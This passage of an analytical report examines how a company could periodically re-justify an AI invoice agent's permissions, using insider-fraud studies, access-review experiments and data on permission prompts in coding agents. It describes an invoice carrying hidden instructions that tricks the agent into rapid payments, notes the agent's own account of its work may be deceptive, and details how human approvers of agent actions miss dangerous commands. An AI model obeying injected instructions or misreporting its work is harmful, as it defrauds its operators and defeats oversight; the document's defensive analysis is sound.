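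Frauds that internal auditors found had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those revealed by tips. The median was 8 months for frauds found through account reconciliation (comparing two sets of records that should agree) and 7 months for those found through automated transaction monitoring.

Audits did better in the CERT files. Cummings and colleagues knew how the fraud was detected in just over half of their cases, and audits found 41% of those. Customer complaints, suspicious co-workers and other non-technical methods found another 39%, and software found only 6%. The studies don't show how often a scheduled review found the fraud, because neither Cummings and colleagues nor ACFE separated routine audits from impromptu ones.

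These percentages also differ from detection rates, which measure the chance that one review notices a justification that has failed. Suppose internal auditors find 15 frauds out of 100. If each fraud went through one audit, the detection rate was 15%. If each could have gone through up to five audits, the rate was closer to 3%. Neither study counted the audits that missed an ongoing fraud, so the detection rate can't be calculated from their data.

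Sometimes the organisation had evidence of the misuse and didn't act on it. One temporary bank employee in the CERT files stole 12 deposit bags containing more than $92,000 over three months. All 12 customers complained that their money hadn't reached their accounts, but the bank didn't start investigating until after the twelfth complaint.

### Surprise audits and job rotation

Organisations that held surprise audits discovered their frauds after a median of 8 months and lost a median of $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 for those that didn't. ACFE treats job rotation and mandatory holidays as a single control, and the medians for organisations with it were 8 months and $65,000, compared with 12 months and $128,000 for those without.

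There are good reasons to think that surprise audits, mandatory holidays and job rotation help expose fraud. An employee who knows the date of an audit can alter the books beforehand, and Cummings and colleagues warn that audits in many organisations have become predictable in timing and content. Holidays and rotation give the employee's work to someone else, who may notice a fraud that needs constant attention to stay hidden. ACFE found that frauds committed by people who refused to take holidays lasted a median of at least 18 months.

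Still, the comparison doesn't show that either control shortened frauds. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 52% held surprise audits and 32% had job rotation or mandatory holidays, compared with 16% and 8% of smaller organisations. The larger ones were also more likely to have each of the other 16 controls in the survey, including hotlines for reporting fraud (85% against 24%), and any of these could have led to earlier discovery.

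Organisations with a code of conduct had half the median loss of those without one, and found their frauds after 12 months instead of 18. A written code is unlikely to halve losses by itself. It is more likely a sign of a better-run organisation, and the same may be partly true of surprise audits.

Thieves may also adapt to surprise audits. If people who plan to steal for years avoid employers that hold them, or take the money quickly and leave, frauds at those employers will be shorter even if the audits never catch anyone. A fairer test would randomly assign surprise audits to some of a bank's branches and compare those branches with the rest. Unannounced checks cost little more than announced ones, so a company can reasonably use them without waiting for such a test, but it shouldn't expect them to halve its exposure.

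### The cases nobody found

All of these studies leave out people who were never caught. Taylor and Snow (2010), who collected cases of Americans who betrayed their country, note that "undetected traitors are not included." Even a known case can take decades to become public. US authorities unsealed the indictment of Velazquez in 2013, thirty years after Cuba recruited her.

Leaving out undiscovered misuse makes the typical case look shorter than it is, because some of the missing frauds may have lasted a whole career. But many brief cases are missing too. If a firm quietly dismisses a clerk after a week of fraud, the case is unlikely to end up in a Secret Service file, and ACFE asked examiners only for their largest case. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that prosecuted frauds may not be typical of insider offences. Nobody knows which omission has the greater effect. The medians and averages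 describe the cases that investigators found and wrote up, and may be far off for misuse in general.

### From insiders to the invoice agent

A company could still use these figures to argue for reviewing its invoice agent every quarter. It would have to assume that misuse follows a change other people can observe, that it then unfolds over many months, and that a reviewer who looks during those months can see the signs. If all three assumptions held, a quarterly review should catch most misuse before the losses become large. However, the evidence for each assumption is mixed even for people, and an agent differs from a person on all three.

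**The evidence that misuse follows an observable change is weak.** In ACFE's survey, 84% of the culprits had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means, and 45% had experienced trouble at work, such as a poor evaluation or fear of losing their job. But the examiners who reported these signs already knew who was guilty, and the survey had no comparison group of honest colleagues, many of whom presumably had money worries too. Cummings and colleagues looked for a common event just before the frauds began, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy or a new assignment, and found none.

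The invoice agent has no debts and no grievance about a missed promotion, but some of the changes that affect it are much easier to date than a change in a person's intentions. The company can know the hour when an administrator edited the prompt or, if the vendor announces it, the vendor replaced the model. It can start a review at that moment, much as continuous vetting of security clearances responds to an arrest or a sudden debt. Such a review won't help with an invoice that contains hidden instructions, because the agent may read and act on it within the same minute. It also won't help if the agent would have given in to a threatening supplier from the start.

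The typical false-billing scheme in ACFE's survey cost $90,000 and took 14 months to discover. People who steal through invoices usually have a reason to go slowly, since a sudden jump in spending would attract attention. An agent that has been tricked into paying a criminal may not spread out its payments this way. At one payment every ten seconds, it could make nineteen payments of $4,900, a total of $93,100, in just over three minutes. A weekly review would do no more than a quarterly one to prevent that loss. A daily limit on total payments would reduce it, as would a waiting period before the agent can pay a newly entered bank account.

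Human insiders can do sudden damage too, especially with software. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study*, an earlier report on the banking and finance sector, describes a "logic bomb", malicious code that waits for a set time or event. In March 2002 it deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers at a financial company, which spent about $3 million on repairs. Removing saboteurs' access on their last day can be too late because, as Cummings and colleagues note, they often prepare such attacks while still employed and carry them out after leaving.

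Some agent failures would be slow enough for a review to catch. The invoice agent might become a little less strict about delivery notes each month. It might also have permission to edit supplier records for a year after it stops needing it before a malicious invoice arrives, and a review during that year could remove the permission first. Periodic review therefore seems better suited to finding authority that an agent no longer needs than to interrupting misuse that has already begun.

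Running copies of an agent makes the problem larger. If the company runs an agent with the same model and prompt in forty subsidiaries, an invoice that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, and a criminal can send it to all forty on the same morning. People, by contrast, have to recruit each other before they can misuse their authority together, and recruiting is risky. About half of ACFE's cases involved more than one culprit, but only 16% of the CERT cases involved collusion. The median loss in ACFE's survey was $324,000 when three or more people took part, compared with $55,000 for someone acting alone.

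Copies also weaken the separation of duties, the accounting rule that one person shouldn't control a whole transaction. If one copy enters the bank details and another approves the payment, both steps may rest on the same judgement. One advantage is that a failure in one copy is a warning about all forty, so the company can suspend them together, whereas an employer who catches a dishonest clerk learns little about the others.

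The people around an insider often know that something is wrong. Cummings and colleagues cite an earlier study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, which found that someone else knew about the insider's actions before or during 85% of them. Coworkers can notice a person's new car or overhear a phone call, but they can't observe an AI agent in this way. Some tips will still come in, because suppliers will complain if their money goes to the wrong account, but a payment to an invented supplier leaves nobody to complain. One accountant in the CERT files added a fictitious employee to a client's payroll and collected the wages for six years, until her supervisor, who owned the client company, was about to buy a house and noticed that money was missing.

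Disclosure by the insider is a poor substitute. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a top secret clearance, had to report his contacts with foreign nationals, but Herbig recounts that he altered his Chinese lover's name on the forms to make it look like a man's. The invoice agent's account of its own work deserves the same caution, because that account may be deceptive or mistaken.

The company can instead keep a full log of every invoice the agent reads, every supplier record it edits and every payment it makes, which no employer could do with an accountant's whole working day. The log has to be stored where the agent can't alter it, and someone or something has to read it. Investigators are known to have used transaction, database or access logs in only about a fifth of the CERT cases with enough information. Most of the frauds relied on ordinary authorised access or on simple ways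 around the rules. A change of bank details followed by a payment can look equally normal. It stands out only if a program checks whether anyone phoned the supplier in between, and that check can run on every payment, without waiting for a review.

With such a log, surprise audits matter less for an agent than for an accountant, because the agent can't tidy up the record of last month's actions before the auditor arrives. An equivalent of job rotation may be more useful. For one week every few months, the company could give the same invoices to a clerk or to another vendor's model and investigate each disagreement about whether to pay. A second copy of the same agent would be cheaper, but it would probably make the same mistakes.

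## Periodic recertification: reviewing every permission on a calendar

The insider-threat studies covered frauds that were discovered, so they can't show how many scheduled reviews missed a fraud. Research on periodic recertification comes closer to showing this because it records what reviewers decided about each permission, but there is little of it. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites only four earlier studies.

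### One campaign from start to finish

A company runs periodic recertification as a series of campaigns. In Okta's *Access Certifications*, a commercial product for this purpose, an administrator chooses each campaign's start date and duration, the applications or groups it covers, the users, and the reviewers.

The company then needs a list of every entitlement within that scope. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) describes a campaign at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The data came from the company's personnel and application systems. Those systems link permissions to accounts, but the company showed reviewers employees' names instead to make the list easier to read.

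Each line on the list goes to a reviewer, usually the employee's supervisor and sometimes the application's administrator. A supervisor is likely to know that someone has changed jobs, but may not know what a permission like "FIN_AP_07" allows. The administrator is more likely to know what the permission does than whether the employee still needs it.

The reviewer approves or revokes each permission. Okta's software can remove revoked permissions automatically. If an administrator removes them by hand, each one keeps working until the administrator does so.

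The last step is to give auditors proof of the review. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to companies that handle payment card data, assessors interview the responsible staff and examine the documented results of past reviews. These records can show that someone made a decision on every permission and that management signed off, but they show little about how carefully anyone decided. A manager who spends a morning reviewing forty permissions may produce the same report, apart from the time stamps, as one who clicks "approve" forty times in a minute.

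Large campaigns involve hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of thousands of permissions. According to Baumer and colleagues, an organisation may not finish one review before the next starts.

### The intervals that current rules set

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, requires an organisation to review its accounts but lets it choose the interval (an "organization-defined frequency"). The catalogue's examples of account types include service accounts, which programs use instead of people. Under a separate control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the privileges attached to accounts need periodic review to determine whether the rationale for them "remains valid". This is very close to re-justification, since the review covers the reason for the grant as well as the grant itself.

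The payment card standard is more specific and requires a company to review all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months, including vendors' accounts. The company must check that the access still suits each person's job, correct any that doesn't, and have management acknowledge the result. For application and system accounts, the company sets the review interval through its own documented risk analysis, which assessors examine. These reviews must confirm that the access is still appropriate for the account's function. Both requirements became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

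Under these rules, an AI agent with its own account would probably count as an application or system account, so the company could choose the review interval. An agent that logs in with an employee's password would be using a user account, which the company must review every six months. Giving an agent its own identity is the better practice, but it has the looser review deadline.

The guidance for the six-month rule explains why leftover access is dangerous but gives no calculation for the interval. It suggests that a direct manager review a team's access monthly and a senior manager quarterly, so that the company reliably meets the deadline. Baumer and colleagues also name the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Basel III banking framework, German banking rules and the US health-privacy law HIPAA as sources of periodic reviews, and say most organisations only have to hold them yearly.

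The manufacturing company's invoice agent handles no card data, so the payment card standard doesn't apply to it. The company needs its own reasons for reviewing the agent's permissions monthly, quarterly or yearly.

### Four premises behind the calendar

The case for reviewing permissions on a calendar depends on four premises:

1. The reasons for a grant stop holding at some point.
2. A reviewer who looks at the grant can tell that they have.
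3. A reviewer who can tell will revoke the grant.
4. The interval between reviews is short compared with the time that serious harm takes.

The first premise is safe to assume for many grants, including the invoice agent's permission to edit supplier records. Whether the fourth holds depends on the kind of harm. It is plausible when an unneeded permission sits idle for a year before an attacker exploits it, but false when a tricked agent pays out $93,100 in three minutes.

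The second and third premises concern reviewers, and their weaknesses compound. If reviewers recognise half of the failed grants and revoke half of the ones they recognise, a review ends only a quarter of the failed grants.

### A quarterly campaign with 855 reviewers

Groll and colleagues studied one of the company's regular quarterly reviews. It covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions in 13 application systems, and it required 71,464 decisions from 855 reviewers. The reviewers kept 67,116 entitlements (93.9%) and revoked 887 (1.2%). They made no decision on the remaining 3,461 (4.8%), for reasons that included illness and technical problems. Undecided entitlements outnumbered revoked ones almost four to one, so the company's rule for missing answers could have affected more access than the reviewers' revocations did.

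Groll's team then looked for approvals that were probably wrong. Nobody had a list of correct answers, so the team trained a model on each reviewer's decisions to predict how that person would decide other cases. The software flagged an approval if too few of the other reviewers' models predicted that the entitlement would be approved.

The first version approved almost everything because nearly all the decisions it was trained on were approvals. It also used models of reviewers who had only dealt with the marketing department to help decide on software developers' permissions. The team therefore gave more weight to models of reviewers who had decided many similar cases.

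The improved version flagged 33 of the 34,744 entitlements that reviewers had approved on one large application, and experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 of those approvals were wrong. Two of the employees concerned had left the company during the previous month. Their manager, who knew this, marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who didn't know approved four others. This is a failure of the second premise, since the administrator had no way to tell that the access was unnecessary. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily.

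The 30 confirmed errors are a minimum, because the team chose a strict threshold to keep the number of cases small enough for experts to discuss. The method also can't find mistakes that most reviewers share. If every department head approves an obsolete permission because it has always been on the list, the models will learn to approve it too.

### Why 1.2% and 22.8% are hard to compare

Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts in access management what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, meaning granted without an actual need. The average answer was 22.8%. They contrast this with the 1.2% that reviewers revoked in Groll's campaign, which suggests that reviewers miss nearly all of the excess.

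The two figures describe different populations. The 22.8% is the average of ten experts' estimates about organisations in general, and the 1.2% comes from counting decisions at one company in one quarter. That company already reviewed its permissions every quarter, so earlier campaigns may have removed much of the excess. The experts were consultants, engineers or managers in the field, and the researchers found them through personal and professional contacts. People who work on access problems may overestimate how common they are. Baumer and one co-author work for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews, and that is another reason to prefer a count to an estimate.

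Groll's data fit both rates, and which one is right matters a great deal for judging the reviewers. If 22.8% of the 71,464 entitlements were excessive, the reviewers removed at most 887 of about 16,300, or about 5%. If only 1.5% were excessive, they may have removed 887 of about 1,070, or 83%.

A company could settle the matter by having people who know the work examine a few hundred randomly chosen entitlements in depth just before a campaign. It could then compare their findings with the ordinary reviewers' decisions.

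### An experiment in which the right answers were known

Baumer and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by inventing a company. Their 102 participants came from a German university, and most were studying business informatics and IT security. Each played the manager of a marketing department with teams for graphic design, social media and events. A one-page document described each team's work and the harm that excessive or missing permissions could cause.

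Every participant then reviewed the same 160 permissions in a commercial review tool. The researchers had made half of them legitimate and half excessive, and a careful reader could work out which were which from the document. One participant would win a €100 gift card in a raffle, regardless of performance. The review took an average of 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision.

Half of the permissions were excessive at the start, compared with an average of 21.6% of those that remained at the end. The reported averages imply that a typical participant removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and 9 of the 80 legitimate ones. All but three participants improved the permissions overall.

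The researchers also tested whether a preselected answer changes what reviewers do. They randomly assigned 34 participants to each of three versions of the tool. One had no preselection, one had "accept" preselected on every line, and one had "reject" preselected. Participants could change any preselected answer.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions removed, of 80 | Legitimate permissions removed, of 80 | Excessive share of what remained |
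|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 | 22.9% |

The two middle columns follow from the averages Baumer and colleagues report. Preselecting "reject" led participants to remove more of both kinds. The last column is still highest for that group, probably because it averages participants' individual results, so a few very poor reviews can raise it.

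The number of revocations differed significantly between the groups, but the quality of the reviews did not. That doesn't prove that preselection has no effect on quality, because with 34 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Several of the experts had worried that reviewers would accept whatever the tool preselected. Two participants seem to have done that, one by accepting everything and one by rejecting everything, but the rest often overruled the tool. When the researchers regrouped the decisions so that the preselected answer was always right, the excessive share was still 17.8%, compared with 23.8% when it was always wrong. The invoice agent's reviewer might likewise overrule a good recommendation, so a company can't assume that adding recommendations to its review tool will fix the results.

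Participants who worked longer didn't generally make better decisions, although the six who finished in six minutes or less were well below average in accuracy. Participants also had a fairly realistic idea of how well they had done. A company could therefore ask reviewers how confident they are and recheck the reviews that were very fast or that the reviewer was unsure about.

### Why the students revoked so much more than the managers

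The students revoked 44% of the permissions they reviewed, while the reviewers in Groll's campaign revoked 1.2%. Much of this gap comes from the design of the experiment, since half of the permissions the students reviewed were excessive, a larger share than any real company is likely to have.

The students are also a poor model for managers, because they removed more than a tenth of the legitimate permissions. If the reviewers in Groll's campaign had done the same, they would have removed roughly 6,000 to 8,000 permissions that people needed, several times as many as they revoked in total. A company would probably stop such a campaign within hours.

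Still, some of the gap probably reflects real differences in how easy the decision was and in the consequences of revoking. The students had everything they needed on one page. Managers often don't, because permissions may have cryptic names and the person who knows what one does may work in another department. Groll notes that a manager may not fully understand what a permission allows.

The students also had nothing at stake. Baumer and colleagues point out that revoking a real permission goes against a real person's interests. Approving is safer for a manager who isn't sure, because the manager alone is responsible for a mistaken revocation but shares the blame for a mistaken approval with everyone who approved the permission in earlier reviews.

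But consequences can't fully explain this, because students who saw no preselected answer kept 57.8% of the permissions when they should have kept 50%, even though nobody would have complained about a revocation. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to change an existing arrangement, and that describing the permissions as already granted was enough to trigger that reluctance.

The volume of work is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the reviewers in Groll's campaign averaged 84 decisions each, about half as many as the students, though some may have had hundreds. But the reviewers had to repeat the task every quarter alongside their normal jobs, whereas the students did it once.

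None of these studies varied the causes one at a time. A useful follow-up would give students a list in which only 3% of permissions are excessive and deduct money for every legitimate permission they remove. If the students then behaved like managers, better information alone would be unlikely to improve real reviews much.

### When reviews fail, companies hold more of them

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed practitioners about access reviews and identified five challenges. The first is scale, because the number of users and permissions grows quickly. Another is technical complexity, which Baumer and colleagues describe as a lack of knowledge, since reviewers don't understand the roles and permissions on their lists. Reviewers also make errors and have to handle exceptional cases, such as an employee who has extra access while covering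 for a colleague on leave.

The remaining challenge is how often managers have to do reviews, which they don't consider part of their real work. Some don't take part, and the review fails. Baumer and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, report that some organisations hold reviews every quarter when they need only one a year, hoping that lack of participation won't make them fail.

Running frequent campaigns makes sense if the aim is to pass an audit. Suppose each campaign has a 60% chance of getting enough responses. A company that runs four a year has a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, if the results are independent. But the extra campaigns may wear reviewers out. If the chance of success falls to 30% per campaign, the company has only a 76% chance of completing one in a year. It could still describe its reviews as quarterly, although many permissions would go far longer than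 three months without review. A short interval can therefore be a sign of poor reviews.

The experts interviewed by Baumer and colleagues described other ways reviewers avoid the work. One company required a written note for each permission, and a reviewer typed question marks into every field to get past the check, which left a record of a review that hadn't taken place. Another expert had seen colleagues set up filters that moved the reminder emails to a folder they never opened.

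Better tools help somewhat, mostly by saving time. Jaferian and colleagues concluded that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They built an interface called AuthzMap around this idea and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. Reviewers worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but their accuracy improved in only one task and got worse in another. A company would still need another way to make decisions more accurate.

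### When reviewers remove very little

Companies can easily count the permissions a review removes, though most can't tell how many excessive ones it misses. *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (Schira, 2018), an article for the IT audit association ISACA, recommends using the removal rate to set the interval between reviews. If five users have five entitlements each and a review removes two of the 25, the rate is 8%. Schira advises considering more frequent reviews if they lead to many unexplained and important changes, and less frequent reviews if they lead to few such changes.

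This advice makes sense because some companies connect their personnel system to their access system, so that software automatically removes employees' access the day they leave or change jobs. That leaves less for reviewers to find, and a manual review may not be worth doing. Schira also suggests reviewing high-risk access quarterly and read-only access annually, which would let managers focus on the access where mistakes do the most harm.

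Inattentive reviewers can produce a low removal rate even when many entitlements are unjustified. Consider two companies with 10,000 entitlements each. At the first, 130 are unjustified, and reviewers remove 120 of them. At the second, 2,400 are unjustified, and reviewers also remove 120. Both have a removal rate of 1.2%, but the first company has 10 unjustified entitlements left and the second has 2,280. If both reviewed less often because of this low rate, the first would save money at little risk, but the second would have even fewer chances to remove the 2,280 that remain.

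Schira acknowledges that a very low figure could mean either extremely good controls or reviewer fatigue. This undermines the advice for a company with no other evidence, because it can't tell which explanation is right from the removal rate alone. Groll's campaign also had a removal rate of 1.2%, and reviewers there had approved access for people who had left the company.

A high removal rate is also ambiguous, because it may mean that someone is granting too much access or that reviewers are removing permissions people need. The students removed 44%, some by mistake.

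### Testing reviewers with planted entries

A method from crowd labelling, in which many people sort items such as pictures of galaxies, could separate these possibilities. Groll mentions that some projects test labellers' accuracy with "gold labels", items whose correct answer the organisers already know. Groll's team didn't use them in its campaign.

A company could test its reviewers by adding fake permissions that should be revoked to an access review. It might list a marketing employee as having access to the payroll system, or show that an employee who changed departments still has their old access. The fake entries should look real but grant nothing, so that approving one does no harm. The share that reviewers revoke is an estimate of how often they catch real permissions that should be revoked.

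Suppose reviewers remove 1.2% of the real entitlements and catch 40% of the planted ones. If the planted entitlements were as hard to spot as the real unjustified ones, and all the real removals were correct, about 3% of real entitlements were unjustified before the review and 1.8% remain. If reviewers had instead caught 95% of the planted entitlements, less than 0.1% would remain, and the company could review less often. At 40%, it should find out why reviewers are missing so many before it changes the interval in either direction.

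The company also needs to include some entries it has recently confirmed are necessary. Otherwise, a reviewer who revokes everything would get a perfect score.

The number of planted entries limits how much the company can learn. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish attentive reviewers from those who approve everything, but too wide to compare departments. A large company could plant a hundred entries across a campaign and add at most one or two to any manager's list.

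Planted entries are also likely to be easier to spot than real ones, because the person who invents them knows what is wrong with them. For example, a marketing employee with payroll access is a more obvious mistake than a finance employee who has kept one permission from an old project. Copying entries from real failures in earlier reviews would reduce this problem.

Reviewers may resent the tests. The experts interviewed by Baumer and colleagues considered it very important that staff accept the team running the reviews, and one said that people report their errors more readily to a team they find approachable. It seems best to tell reviewers that each campaign contains some test entries, but not which ones. The company also needs to label the test entries as tests in its records, or an auditor who finds an approved permission for an employee who doesn't exist will draw the wrong conclusion.

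### A quarterly review of the invoice agent

On 31 March, the head of accounts payable receives a list of the invoice agent's four permissions. Each line shows a permission's name and two buttons, "approve" and "revoke". The list doesn't show that the clerk corrected the last faulty supplier record on 10 January.

The two permissions to read documents are easy to approve, since the agent still needs them to match invoices to orders. The permission to edit supplier records also looks normal, because the clerks in the department have it too. The list doesn't show that the company granted it for a temporary clean-up. Unless the head of accounts payable remembers this, the review will fail at the second premise.

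The company could fix this by printing on each line the original reason for the permission and the fact that would show whether that reason still holds. A line would read: "Edit supplier records. Granted to correct errors from the move to new software. Faulty records remaining: 0." The reviewer would no longer have to remember or guess why the permission was granted.

The permission to pay invoices needs different evidence. The company granted it partly because the agent did well in a trial, and the list doesn't show whether the vendor has replaced the model since then. The permission's entry should include the date of the last change to the model or prompt and the result of rerunning the trial after that change. If nobody has rerun it, the head of accounts payable should treat the agent's competence as unverified instead of approving the permission out of habit.

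Even a much better list of permissions won't show whether the agent's goals have changed or a rule is now missing from its notes, so someone still has to check payments and read the notes.

The third premise may hold better for an agent than for an employee. The agent won't be offended if it loses a permission, and no colleague has to explain the decision to it. But the head of accounts payable will still get complaints if another faulty record turns up and the agent can't fix it. The company can make revoking easier by promising to restore any needed permission within an hour. A mistaken revocation would then cause an hour's delay, and the reviewer would have less reason to approve a permission just in case.

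If the company runs the agent in forty subsidiaries, the list grows to 160 lines, the same number as in the student experiment. Baumer and colleagues recommend grouping related permissions so that reviewers can make one decision about each group. The head of accounts payable could make one decision about the permission to edit supplier records for all the subsidiaries with no faulty records left, then review the few others separately. Approving the permission for all forty together would be quicker, but the agent would keep it in many subsidiaries where it is no longer justified.

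The company can also plant an unneeded permission in the list, such as letting the agent read payroll records. If the head of accounts payable approves it, the company knows it can't rely on the other approvals either. The company learns less if the head revokes it, because payroll access stands out on an invoice agent's list far more than an old permission to edit supplier records.

Even if the review on 31 March works perfectly and the IT department removes the editing permission the same day, the agent will have held it for eighty days after the clean-up ended. An invoice with hidden instructions could have arrived on any of those days.

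## Just-in-time elevation: asking again each time authority is needed

The invoice agent kept its editing permission for those eighty days because it was a standing permission. With just-in-time elevation, the agent would have had to ask before each round of corrections and would have had no reason to ask again once the clean-up was over.

### From request to removal

*What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM guide (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), describes the usual sequence. A person or program requests access to a specific resource for a set time and gives a reason. The system checks the requester's identity more strictly than at an ordinary login. The request is then approved or denied, either by a human or under a written policy. If it is approved, the system grants access with a set expiry, logs what the requester does, and removes the access when the task ends or the time runs out.

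Microsoft sells a system of this kind for human administrators, called Privileged Identity Management. It lets a company make someone "eligible" for a powerful role. An eligible administrator has none of the role's powers until they activate it by choosing a duration, up to a set maximum, and giving a reason. The company can also require a second login check or an approver's consent. When the time is up, the administrator has to activate the role again. While it is active, they have the same access as someone who holds the role permanently.

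Two settings can undo much of the benefit. Approval is optional, and if it isn't required, an administrator can type a reason and start work without anyone reading the reason. Eligibility can also be permanent. The right to ask is itself a grant, and someone who moved to another department three years ago may still have it. The service also offers periodic access reviews to check whether people still need their roles.

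Microsoft also prevents anyone, including human administrators, from making an AI agent a Global Administrator or letting it manage every user account. To reduce repeated consent prompts, it lets an administrator attach permissions to a blueprint, the template from which a company creates its agents. Every agent made from the blueprint inherits those permissions. But if the manufacturing company created its forty invoice agents from one blueprint, a single approval would cover all of them, as well as a forty-first in a subsidiary with no faulty records.

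At the extreme, a person approves every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to this in its manual mode, where it stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to use an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control.

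### What has to be true for this to work

Asking each time re-justifies an agent's authority only if the request shows whether the need is real, the approver examines the request, and the extra authority ends afterward.

It is easier to judge whether an agent needs a permission when it requests it for a specific task than when the permission appears on a quarterly list. If the agent no longer needs the permission, it will have no legitimate reason to request it, so nobody has to notice that the permission has become unnecessary. But a request shows only that the agent is trying to use the permission, and an agent deceived by a fraudulent invoice will also request permission to pay it.

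The effects of a grant can also outlast it. If the agent changes a supplier's bank account during a five-minute grant, every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account. The agent makes those payments under its ordinary payment permission, which it never has to request.

Whether approvers examine requests is the condition with the most evidence, and most of that evidence is discouraging.

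### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all of the commands may be harmless and wanted. As in access reviews, planting requests that should be refused can help test whether users read the prompts.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

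The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about one in twenty. Adding a reviewer like these testers after auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

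Working developers may be more attentive than these testers. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were more obviously dangerous than many real ones would be. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it could also arise if the people who got through fifty prompts were those who click quickly. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands.

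Low stakes can't be the whole explanation. The students in the access-review experiment also had nothing at stake, yet they caught about three-quarters of the excessive permissions. But they were looking for excess and there was plenty of it, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task and saw a single bad command among dozens of good ones. A head of accounts payable who approves an agent's requests between other jobs is in a position much closer to the testers'.

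### People did better with plain language, but fewer prompts didn't help

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher refusal rate in a study of people with no software background. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and arranging an airport trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including any money, data or recipient involved.

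Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. This result cannot be credited to the wording alone, because the study differs from Anthropic's in too many other ways. The day was short, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants who had just refused one action had a reason to read the next. Participants also seem to have judged actions more by whether they were harmful than by whether anyone had asked for them. Nobody had asked the assistant to announce publicly that the user was travelling or to phone the airport, but only 7 of 34 participants allowed the announcement, while 30 of 34 allowed the call.

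Yan's results give little support to the idea of reducing fatigue by asking less often and only about doubtful actions. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions by itself and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven cases of overreach. Those participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 prompts, although most of the requests they saw deserved a refusal. This suggests that people won't automatically read ten requests more carefully than eighteen, but eighteen may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

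### How users turn requests back into standing authority

Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to choose broad "remember my approval" options. This has already happened on a large scale among Claude Code users. The table gives Anthropic's figures; the allow-rule figure is from June 2026.

| What users did | Share | How long the authority lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a rule by hand that allows certain shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users | Until someone deletes the rule |
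| Turned prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users | For the session, or in the case of "don't ask again", for all future sessions in that project |
| Began work with prompts already off | 25% of interactive sessions | Until the session ends or the user changes the setting |

Many of the handwritten rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of users had exempted nearly every command from review. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

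The "don't ask again" button is the clearest case of elevation becoming permanent. According to Anthropic's documentation, clicking it for a shell command saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to every later session there, whereas approval to edit files ends with the session. A developer who clicks the button to get a test finished has therefore created standing authority with no review date.

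Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat it as proof that the user would want the same answer in future.

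*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

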